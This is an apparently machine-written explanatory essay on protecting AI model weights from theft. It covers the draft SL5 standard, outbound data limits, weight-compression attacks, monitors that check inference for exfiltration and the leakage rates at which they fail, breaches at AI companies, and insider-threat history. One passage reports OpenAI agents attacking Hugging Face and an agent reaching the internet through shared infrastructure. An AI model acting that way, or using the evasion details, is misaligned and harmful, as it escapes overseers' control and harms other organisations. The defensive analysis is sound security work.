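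Nevo's proposal comes closer to testing hardware against state attackers. He wants government test sites for physical attacks on AI hardware, and quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with methods that commercial testers cannot use. The agencies would probably keep the details secret, so customers would have to trust the result without seeing the evidence. The result would also apply only to the hardware generation they tested, and NVIDIA now releases a new one about every year or two.

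## Isolated networks, outbound limits and remote access for researchers

Even a sealed accelerator in a guarded building has to send its results somewhere, and an intruder may be able to send weights out the same way. The simplest protection is an air gap, meaning no network connects the protected machines to the outside. But people still have to do research on those machines, so the draft SL5 standard adds further barriers inside the air gap.

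### The network in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues put model development, training and the company's internal use of its models on one network, the SL5 Network, which has no outside connection and serves no customers. It may link several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, but every machine on it must be in a Red Zone.

Within the network, Weight Enclaves hold the machines that need the weights themselves to train a model, run it or let researchers study its internal workings. Each Weight Enclave occupies a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Models that the company considers less dangerous can run outside the enclaves.

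A Weight Enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and signed, so nobody may write code there interactively. Many researchers work that way. They change a line, run the program, look at the result and change it again. Suppose each cycle takes 12 minutes, so a researcher completes 40 in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing add 15 minutes to each, she completes 17. She could develop her program on a weaker model outside the enclave and bring in only the finished version, but this won't help much if she is studying something that only the strongest model does.

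The rest of the SL5 Network has looser rules, and researchers can try out unreviewed code there. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of the experiments. The models stay in the Weight Enclaves, while their experiments run outside them on confined machines with few privileges.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so an attacker who breaks one must still break the other. If each had a 5 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. But two suppliers may use the same software library, in which case one flaw could defeat both encryptors. Traffic from a Weight Enclave must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the Red Zone. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly practical across a continent.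 Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a state, even with several encryptors.

An air-gapped network also needs training data and software updates, and either can carry an attack. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably crossed an air gap on USB drives. A thief would also have to get the weights back out, a step that sabotage doesn't require.

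Network isolation is weaker without an air gap. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI's timeline of the events around the attack records that an agent had already reached the internet through shared infrastructure in May. In its statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and tighter control of access to weights.

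### Why training may have to stay in one building

When a company trains one model at two sites, each site works on different examples and calculates how every weight should change. The sites then have to combine their results. For a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, one set of changes takes up about two terabytes, as much as the model itself.

In ordinary training, the machines combine their changes after every step. If a step takes 20 seconds, there are 4,320 steps in a day, and each site would have to send about 8,600 terabytes a day. A Weight Enclave with an outbound limit of one gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days to send the changes from a single step.

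Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers only on encrypted physical media, such as disks carried between sites. With one delivery a day, the two copies of the model would diverge for 4,320 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, worked on small models with an exchange every 500 steps, which would take a little under three hours here. Nobody knows whether training a frontier model would work with a gap almost nine times as long.

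As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning in which sites exchange data by disk once a day. In reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which each site can do separately, so infrequent exchanges may do less harm. If training can't be split between sites, a company would need enough power and chips for the whole run in one place.

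The disks can also bypass the outbound limit, since a small case of them can hold an entire model. Encryption protects the model from a thief who can't get the key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want two authorised people to approve any operation on the weights, for example by splitting a key so that neither can use it alone.

### How long a theft takes

An outbound limit can work even if nobody notices the theft. Hardware at the edge of the Weight Enclave lets through only a fixed amount of data, whatever the software inside tries to send. The time a thief needs is

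days = size of the weights ÷ (compression ratio × data he can send per day)

Sending two terabytes without compression at one gigabyte a day takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The limit has to apply to all copies of the model combined, because if five Weight Enclaves held the same model and each could send a gigabyte a day, an attacker inside all five could copy it all in 400 days.

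Outbound limits do little to protect code or ideas. At the same rate, an attacker could take a one-gigabyte repository in a day and a kilobyte of secrets in a tenth of a second.

Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure for the limit. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than anything the researchers need to take out. A limit of one gigabyte a day would allow about 250 million tokens of text, at four bytes each. Divided among a thousand researchers, that is 250,000 tokens each, roughly the length of two novels.

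AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could need far more. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 17 megabytes a day, and ten thousand of them produce 173 gigabytes. A limit high enough for that would let two terabytes out in under 12 days. This is a serious problem for the draft, because its main example of a company that needs SL5 is one whose models do most of its AI research.

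Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the Weight Enclave, or having the model send only general plans for weaker models to carry out. If reasoning made up 95 per cent of the text, discarding it would leave the ten thousand agents sending out less than nine gigabytes a day.

### Shrinking the weights first

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Companies already shrink models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but a thief can compress them further because the stolen model doesn't have to work until it has been repaired. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much smaller this makes the file.

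They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a table. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. After unpacking the model, they trained it further to recover its abilities. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 per cent. The last column shows how long it would take to send out two terabytes of 16-bit weights at each compression ratio, with a limit of one gigabyte a day.

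| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score before | Score after repair | Days to steal 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 254 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 144 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 376 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 70.5 | 61.2 | 283 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 70.5 | 48.5 | 188 |

Brown and colleagues describe the second row as 16-fold compression, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at that level of compression. The larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, almost half of its advantage over guessing. It may have lost more because the researchers repaired it with 50 million tokens of training, compared with a billion for the smaller model. A model with random weights scored little better than chance after the same training,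 so most of the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, which would reduce the 2,000 days to less than two weeks. But they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Both models in the table are much smaller than frontier models, and a multiple-choice exam might not reveal damage that would ruin a long piece of work. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would not slow the thief, because compressing them to 1.15 bits per weight would leave the same 144 gigabytes to send.

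If an attacker could compress the weights 14-fold, a company would have to limit outbound data to about 200 megabytes a day to make stealing them take two years. With 160-fold compression, the limit would be 17 megabytes a day, about what one of those busy agents writes.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights from a public service, where the outbound limit has to be high enough to serve customers. They assumed that the attacker had reached the unencrypted weights, could get them out only over the network, and controlled up to 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily accounts. They also assumed that at most a tenth of the data sent to those accounts could be stolen weights, and that the company had a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day.

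Using the highest values they allow, Brown and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 6,000 days to steal a language model if users receive only text, with a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises that chance to 83 per cent. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed model takes less than four days. They therefore recommend keeping language models on separate servers from those that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

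The result depends heavily on the daily chance of detection. If it were 1 per cent, the attacker's chance of completing the 188-day theft would fall to 15 per cent. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculation ignores the computing needed to compress the weights, which the company might notice, and that a busier attacker may be easier to detect.

They had limited success with defences. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. They hindered the thief more by regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but they also found a way to undo this for a single layer. A hidden mark in the weights, recording where and when a copy was made, took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. The thief's repairs use many times more tokens, so this doesn't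 show that the mark would survive them. The mark also helps only if somebody can examine the stolen copy, which a state would probably keep secret.

### Checking answers before they leave

A company can also check whether its servers are producing the answers they should. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed that a separate trusted server repeat the model's calculations and compare the results. Some mismatches are normal because of small numerical differences between machines, and a thief could try to disguise altered answers as normal mismatches.

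They estimated that, for a model with 30 billion weights, their method would leave a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to use, slowing the theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. This assumes no compression, and 14-fold compression would cut the time to about two weeks.

A year later, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token this method classed as dangerous. The alarm missed every simulated theft by an attacker with limited knowledge of the server and went off on all the normal traffic used for comparison. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the alarm's design was partly the later team's choice.

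Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own monitor adds up evidence over many answers. It has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that normal traffic continues to resemble the traffic they used to set it up. On four open models, it detected the less informed attacker every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A better-informed attacker was harder to catch. Within 250 answers, the monitor always detected him on one model when he took about 0.026 bits per token, but never on another at 0.030, and it also did poorly on a third. These last two models both use only part of their network for each token, as many large models do, but the researchers warn that four models are too few to show that this is the cause.

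At 0.030 bits per token, leaking two terabytes of weights compressed 14-fold would take about 38 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500, which might be a few long answers. This kind of monitoring can therefore make stealing the weights very slow without protecting the key that decrypts a stolen copy.

### Letting researchers see code without taking it

Few researchers need to copy the weights, but most have to read code and see results. Companies can restrict their access in several ways, which work best together.

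A locked workstation has its USB ports disabled and runs only approved software. This stops an employee from copying files to a USB drive and keeps out much malicious software. It does not help against an intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved program, or against a camera pointed at the screen.

With a remote desktop, the files stay on a server and the researcher's laptop receives only a picture of the screen. The company turns off file transfer and copying between the two machines. A stolen laptop then contains no code, although an intruder who controls the laptop can still see what the researcher sees and type commands as her.

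A researcher using a remote desktop could photograph the screen. At 50 lines a screen, a training pipeline of 30,000 lines needs 600 photographs, which would take 50 minutes at one every five seconds. Two terabytes of weights, at perhaps 3 kilobytes a screen, would need almost 700 million. Remote desktops therefore protect weights far better than code. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras from Red Zones and require at least two authorised people to be present. These rules prevent most photography, but they also rule out working from home, and a researcher can still memorise a short idea.

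A remote desktop also has to send its screen image over the network. A high-quality video stream of 5 megabits a second adds up to 18 gigabytes in an eight-hour day. Mostly static text needs much less, but a few hundred researchers could still exceed a tight outbound limit. The desktops therefore have to run on the wider SL5 Network, so that only small results leave the Weight Enclave.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login remains useful. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) mentions access tokens for GitHub, a code-hosting service, that expire after an hour. Someone who finds an old token in a log file can't use it. But an intruder with a valid token can download a whole repository within seconds, and one who controls the researcher's machine can wait for it to obtain a new token. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in OpenAI's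 coding agent, Codex, that could have exposed such short-lived tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

Splitting the code into separate repositories limits how much one account can read. On GitHub, a company grants access to a whole repository and cannot hide particular folders. It can require a colleague to approve changes, but as Plumb points out, this does not limit what an account can see. Separate repositories make it harder to change several projects at once, and they don't protect details that employees have copied into documents and chat messages.

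Access logs record who opened which file and when. They can reveal an account that suddenly reads code from ten unfamiliar projects, and after a theft they show what the intruder took. They don't stop anyone by themselves, and they are less useful against an employee who reads only the files she needs for her job.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

The intruder who took details about GPT-4 in 2023 got them from OpenAI's internal Slack channels. The company could have limited the damage by keeping technical discussions in small project channels. Protecting its weights better or splitting its repositories would have made no difference. According to the Reuters report in NDTV, OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, and has since restricted access to sensitive work.

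In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron reached OpenAI's main internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They first exploited a flaw in the software that processed images uploaded to the company's public discussion forum. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* explains that the resulting login tokens carried more permissions than the forum needed, giving access to the owner's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. One employee had connected Codex to the company's GitHub, so the researchers could prove they had got in by using it to propose a harmless change to the code.

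OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it and paid a $6,500 reward. Hacktron's researchers say they stopped without reading or downloading the source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. C5N reports that OpenAI's review found limited reading of commits (records of code changes). OpenAI told Reuters that the repository contains no weights or critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories.

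An air gap would have blocked this route, but login tokens that worked only on the forum would also have been enough and would have cost much less. Short-lived credentials would probably not have helped, since the intruders could act as soon as they had the account. The work took nine person-days, well within the several weeks RAND assumes for professional opportunistic attackers, although these researchers may have been more skilled than RAND had in mind.

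In the third case, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, told Anthropic in early October 2026 that it had entered the company's systems. Its staff had attacked Anthropic's own software for several days without success. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party sales and administration software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages about advanced models.

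Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company said that Cathedral had not reached its source code or weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and that it had cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral benefits from alarming findings because it sells security services to the American government, while Anthropic has an interest in minimising them. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, examined the findings and considered them serious.

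Anthropic's reported statements do not make clear how much the Slack messages revealed about its models. If Cathedral's account is right, the case resembles OpenAI's in 2023, in that the barriers around code and weights held but outsiders could read what employees wrote to each other. An Anthropic developer who resigned in September had already criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary services such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*.

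### What AI agents change

The size of a large repository used to give it some protection, because an intruder had to find the valuable parts. A person reading one line every two seconds would need almost 700 eight-hour days to read ten million lines. At about ten tokens a line, an AI model would have to process 100 million tokens, which would cost up to $500 at the half-cent per thousand that RAND used. But an agent could search for likely files and read only those. A company can use agents in the same way to find secrets that its staff have left in the wrong place.

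Agents also make intruders harder to recognise. An account that reads thousands of files in a few minutes would normally look suspicious, but a company's own coding agents may do this every day.

These agents often work with an employee's permissions, and sometimes keep them when the employee is away. Codex already had access to GitHub, so Hacktron did not have to break in. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should find out which credential each agent uses and everything that credential can reach. He recommends giving every agent its own identity, with access to as few repositories as possible. An agent that only answers questions about code, for example, does not need permission to change it.

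Narrow access makes an agent less useful, since much of its value comes from understanding how different parts of the code fit together. A company could let the agent read widely on an isolated network and limit how much it sends out, but a limit high enough for ordinary work would still allow a short secret through.

### Testing whether research slows down

The draft standard contains no measurements of how fast people work on such a network. A company could measure this before moving everyone there. It would randomly assign similar research tasks to teams on a restricted network and teams on its normal one, then record how long each team takes to get a usable result, including any wait for approval.

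Research tasks vary widely in length. If the standard deviation is half the average, each group would need about 400 tasks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent slowdown. That is a lot for whole projects but reasonable for single experiments. The company should also report the results by type of work, because an average could hide a severe delay for researchers who study a model's internal workings. The tasks should include repairing a failed training run and supervising thousands of agents, since these would strain the signing rules and the outbound limit most.

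The trial would have to last several months, long enough for people to learn the system and start looking for ways around it. During the trial, an outside team with an ordinary researcher's account would try to copy dummy weights and a one-kilobyte secret out of the network. The company would also count every exception it made, such as a temporary connection or a higher outbound limit before a deadline. If the restricted teams stayed within a few per cent of normal speed only because managers kept granting exceptions, the trial would have tested a weaker network than the one in the standard.

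## What other sensitive fields have learned about insiders

Even a company that tightly restricts its network must let some people approve new programs, repair the machines and carry disks between sites. AI companies have published little about how often such people turn against them. Intelligence agencies, nuclear sites, biological laboratories and ordinary businesses have decades of experience with such insiders, much of it from cases that went badly.

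### Americans who spied

The US defence department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the FBI caught a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. The centre keeps a database of American spies. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) used it to study 209 people who spied or tried to. She relied mainly on published accounts such as press reports and biographies. The group includes people who defected, died or made a deal before trial, and some who leaked to journalists or broke export controls. The table sorts them by main motive and by when they began.

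| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Pleasing someone else | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

Money was the main motive for almost half of the spies PERSEREC studied. But among those who began after 1990, divided loyalties (a stronger commitment to another country or cause) were nearly as common as money, and 68 per cent received no payment. An employer that looked only for unexplained wealth would have missed many of them. Coercion was rarely the main motive. These categories are rough, because PERSEREC's staff had to infer motives from published accounts and many spies had more than one.

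Herbig could establish how 207 of the 209 started. A majority, 120, volunteered, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, friends recruited 22 and relatives recruited eight.

Recruits don't always know whom they are helping. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman in Louisiana who worked for a Chinese intelligence contact, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking of retiring from government and becoming a consultant. Kuo paid for restaurant meals and gambling trips, offered him a place in a new consulting firm, and told him his documents would go to Taiwan. Kuo also paid a retired Air Force officer $800 to $1,500 at a time for "opinion papers", supposedly for an academic in Hong Kong. A state could approach an AI researcher the same way, since paid advice and talk of a next job are ordinary parts of a research career. The FBI discovered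 Kuo only because it found his name in another suspected spy's address book.

Formal access mattered less than one might expect. Of the people who started spying after 1990, 44 per cent held no current security clearance. They relied on accomplices, theft, memory or papers kept from earlier jobs, or passed on information that was never classified.

Herbig's study has no comparison group of loyal employees, so it can show that many spies wanted money, but not how much more likely employees who want money are to spy than other employees.

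### Ames, Hanssen and Snowden

Aldrich Ames sold CIA secrets to the Soviet Union, and later to Russia, from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. His betrayals led to the deaths of at least ten intelligence sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes a long series of warnings. Ames passed a polygraph (lie detector) test and a background check when he joined the CIA full-time in 1962, but over the next two decades he got very drunk at two Christmas parties, left a briefcase of classified papers on the subway, left top-secret equipment unsecured, and failed to report a relationship with a Colombian diplomat.

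No office had all the information about Ames. The security office filed memos about the parties, but his supervisors apparently never saw the memos. A supervisor in Mexico City asked headquarters to assess his drinking, and Ames had one counselling session, at which he denied having a problem. The medical office had not asked for his record. His next managers did not hear about the drinking, and in 1983 they put him in charge of the branch that looked for spies and security problems in the CIA's Soviet operations. He began selling secrets within two years. He later bought a $540,000 house with cash on a salary of less than $70,000, apparently without anyone at the CIA asking where the money came from. The committee found "gross negligence" and thought the CIA director's reprimands of 11 senior managers were far too mild, according to *Congressional Report, Tuesday, November 1* (1994), a government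 news summary.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001, would have been much harder to identify from his private life. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes a married father of six who went to Mass every day, spoke out against communism, and had no problem with alcohol, drugs or gambling. He did not spend conspicuously.

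His behaviour at work was far more suspicious. He spent hours reading files about Soviet espionage that he did not need for his job. He broke into colleagues' computers, then told managers he had done it to reveal a security flaw. He tried to install password-cracking software, and when technicians reported it, he said he wanted to connect a printer. The FBI recorded nothing about this in his personnel or security file.

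Hanssen also searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to find out whether anyone was investigating him. The system could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after someone had made an allegation. An automatic alert for employees who look themselves up would have cost little and probably produced few false alarms.

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. In 25 years the FBI reinvestigated his background once, and it never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances. When it searched for the spy, it pursued a CIA employee who turned out to be the wrong man. Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002) reported that a commission under William Webster, a former head of both agencies, found in 2002 that the FBI still did not control its case files adequately.

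Edward Snowden, a contractor, used a system administrator's access to copy many NSA documents, which he gave to journalists in 2013. The evidence of missed warnings is weaker in his case. Newspapers reported that a CIA supervisor had written a critical note about him in 2009, but the CIA denied having suspected him of trying to break into classified files. He wanted to expose surveillance programmes, so a search for debts or foreign payments would not have caught him. The NSA's director soon announced a two-person rule for system administrators, requiring two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action.

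### Nuclear sites and the anthrax letters

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes from nuclear sites, armies, banks and other guarded organisations. Bunn and Sagan picked cases that taught a lesson, so the collection shows how protection fails but not how often.

In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, an insider either took the material or helped the thief. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted longtime employee there. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, which might have been enough for a bomb.

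Conspiracies like this one are hard to stop, because the conspirators may include the people who are supposed to check on each other. Bunn and Sagan cite a RAND database of insider crimes, about 10 per cent of which involved more than one insider. But when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts in most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

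The most damaging insider in biology may have been a man who worked on defences against anthrax. In 2001 somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. The best available evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, who died before he could stand trial. Bunn and Sagan believe he probably did not mean to kill anyone. He had helped develop a controversial anthrax vaccine, and a scare would make his work seem more important, attract funding and increase his patent fees.

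Ivins needed access to anthrax for his job, and colleagues could easily have mistaken his concern about its danger for dedication. Similarly, an employee of an AI company might leak a model to prove that it is dangerous, without wanting to help a foreign state. Screening for foreign ties would not identify either of them.

### Sabotage and theft in business

CERT, a cybersecurity research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied crimes by insiders at American companies. Bunn and Sagan cite its finding that 92 per cent of the computer sabotage cases it studied followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. In 97 per cent of the cases, the saboteur's behaviour had already worried a supervisor or colleague.

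These percentages apply to people who wanted to do damage, and a thief has more reason to stay calm and friendly. In CERT's cases of stolen trade secrets, the thief was often an engineer, scientist or salesperson who took material, usually from his own projects, within about a month of resigning. Many wanted it for their next job. CERT therefore advises companies to review what a departing employee has copied in the previous 30 days. An employee who knows about the review can avoid it by copying the files three months before he resigns, and the review can't show what he remembers.

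### Four failures that recur

Checks at hiring can't detect changes that come later. Ames began spying 23 years after his first background check. Half of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older when they began. An employee may acquire debts, a grievance or new loyalties long after joining, or a criminal may threaten his family. Repeated checks are better, but they still depend on what the employee has done so far and what he tells the investigator.

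Managers often have their own good reasons for ignoring a warning. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. According to Bunn and Sagan, nobody acted because removing an officer was slow and difficult, the Army needed psychiatrists, and some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would seem discriminatory. He was also about to move to another base, where he would be someone else's problem. His written evaluations were all positive. An investigator who had seen his emails to a known extremist read these evaluations and concluded that the emails were research.

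Organisations are also inclined to trust the staff who provide their security. In the RAND database, guards carried out 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Ames and Hanssen both worked in counterintelligence, and Hanssen avoided job moves that he knew would require a polygraph test. The equivalent staff at an AI company are those who grant access, sign approved software and read the logs. They should not be able to change the records of their own actions.

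People also bypass rules that get in the way of their work. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where everyone leaving the vault area had to walk through two radiation detectors. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive detector, so the staff switched that detector off, and every insider knew that Thursday was the day to choose for a theft. John Reece Roth, an American physicist, let a Chinese and an Iranian student work on a military drone project although he had been told that this was illegal. Herbig counts him among her 209 cases, though he seems mainly to have wanted promising students on the project.

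Adding more rules can make this worse. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate by the security researcher Roger Johnston that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. This is one expert's guess, but a company can check its own rules by asking staff which ones they ignore, and then enforce or drop each of those.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Ames's managers did not know that they were looking at a spy, so the warnings were harder to recognize then than they seem in hindsight. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written for the American government, illustrates the difficulty of spotting a spy with a hypothetical agency of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if the agency tests one liar and one truthful person, the liar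 has the more suspicious result nine times out of ten. An index of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

The agency also has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 20 |

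With the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the other 9,990 people. Because innocent people so outnumber spies, they make up almost everyone who fails, and someone who fails has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. To flag just one innocent person per spy caught, the test would have to wrongly flag innocent people 200 times less often.

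Real polygraph tests are probably worse than this. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory experiments, but the questions in almost all the experiments were about a specific event, such as a staged theft. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, so even an honest person may be unsure of the answer. A trained spy may also know how to influence the result.

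A second test of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Of the 1,606 people who failed, about six spies and 256 innocent people would then fail again, or about 40 innocent people per spy. But someone who failed the first test because he was nervous will probably be nervous again. The agency would need a different, better kind of check, but the National Research Council knew of none as accurate as the follow-up tests doctors use after medical screening.

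The proportion of spies in an organisation matters more than the quality of the test. At the same sensitive setting, the test would flag about 20 innocent people for each spy it caught if one person in 100 were a spy, and about 20,000 if one in 100,000 were.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary warning signs. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and 40 per cent of spies have money problems, compared with 20 per cent of loyal employees. An employee with money problems then has about a 1 in 500 chance of being a spy. A manager who decides that such an employee is harmless is nearly always right, which may be why so many managers do so.

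Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had grown tired of checking them. AI companies could have the same trouble with software that looks for unusual behaviour. If it wrongly flagged one employee in 1,000 each day, a company with 10,000 employees would have about 2,500 false alarms in a working year.

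A company can improve these odds by concentrating on a group in which thieves are more common. Suppose ten of the 10,000 employees are thieves, and 1,500 employees leave in a year, including eight of the thieves. A check with the same error rates, applied only to people who are leaving, would catch about six thieves and flag about 240 innocent people, or about 37 for each thief caught, compared with 200 when all employees are checked. Reviewing someone's recent downloads is also much less intrusive than accusing them of lying.

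The National Research Council concluded that American agencies should not rely on polygraph tests to identify spies among their employees, though it accepted that the tests might deter some people and lead others to confess. In 2006 the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using polygraphs to screen staff unless it had a specific reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

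### The two-person rule

A two-person rule does not require an employer to know who the spy is. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies on it for operations on weights. If one employee in 1,000 is compromised, and two people's loyalties are independent, the chance that a given pair are both compromised is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

In practice, two people who must act together are rarely independent. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves held both managers' families hostage, so requiring a second manager added almost no protection. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part, but the court acquitted him. Recruitment by friends and relatives also makes insiders less independent. It accounts for 30 of Herbig's cases, or about one in seven, although not all of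 those recruiters were colleagues.

The second person may also be honest and still approve the request. He may be busy, he may not understand it, or it may come from his boss. If p is the chance that the first person is compromised, q the chance that the second is compromised too when the first is, and d the chance that an honest second person approves a harmful request, then

chance that the pair lets a theft through = p × [q + (1 − q) × d]

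The table uses one in 1,000 for p. The other values are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

| Situation | q | d | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and careful | 0.1% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Shared recruitment | 10% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deference | 0.1% | 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | About 1 in 3,600 |

In the last case the rule still makes theft 3.6 times less likely than if one person could act alone, but the calculation that assumed no shared recruitment or deference gave a thousandfold reduction. Repeated attempts reduce the benefit further. If an honest colleague approves 5 per cent of harmful requests without looking closely, a thief who makes 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through, unless somebody reports him first.

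The one-in-a-million figure also applies to a single pair. If 1,000 employees have the necessary access, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two of them are compromised, even if their loyalties are independent, and those two could pair up if employees choose their own partners. With 50 authorised people the chance falls to about 1 in 840. A company should authorise few people and pick the second person at random, preferably someone from a different team who has no reason to fear the first. The second person needs enough time and knowledge to refuse. These measures would not stop an intruder who controls both people's computers and approves the request as each of them.

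### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

All the studies of spies cover only people who were eventually identified. PERSEREC added 36 people to its database between 2008 and 2015, some of whom had started spying many years before. Of the 155 people in Herbig's study who passed on information, 56 did so for at least five years. The average duration for all spies may be longer, because the best ones are still unknown, or shorter, if many people stop after one theft and never attract attention.

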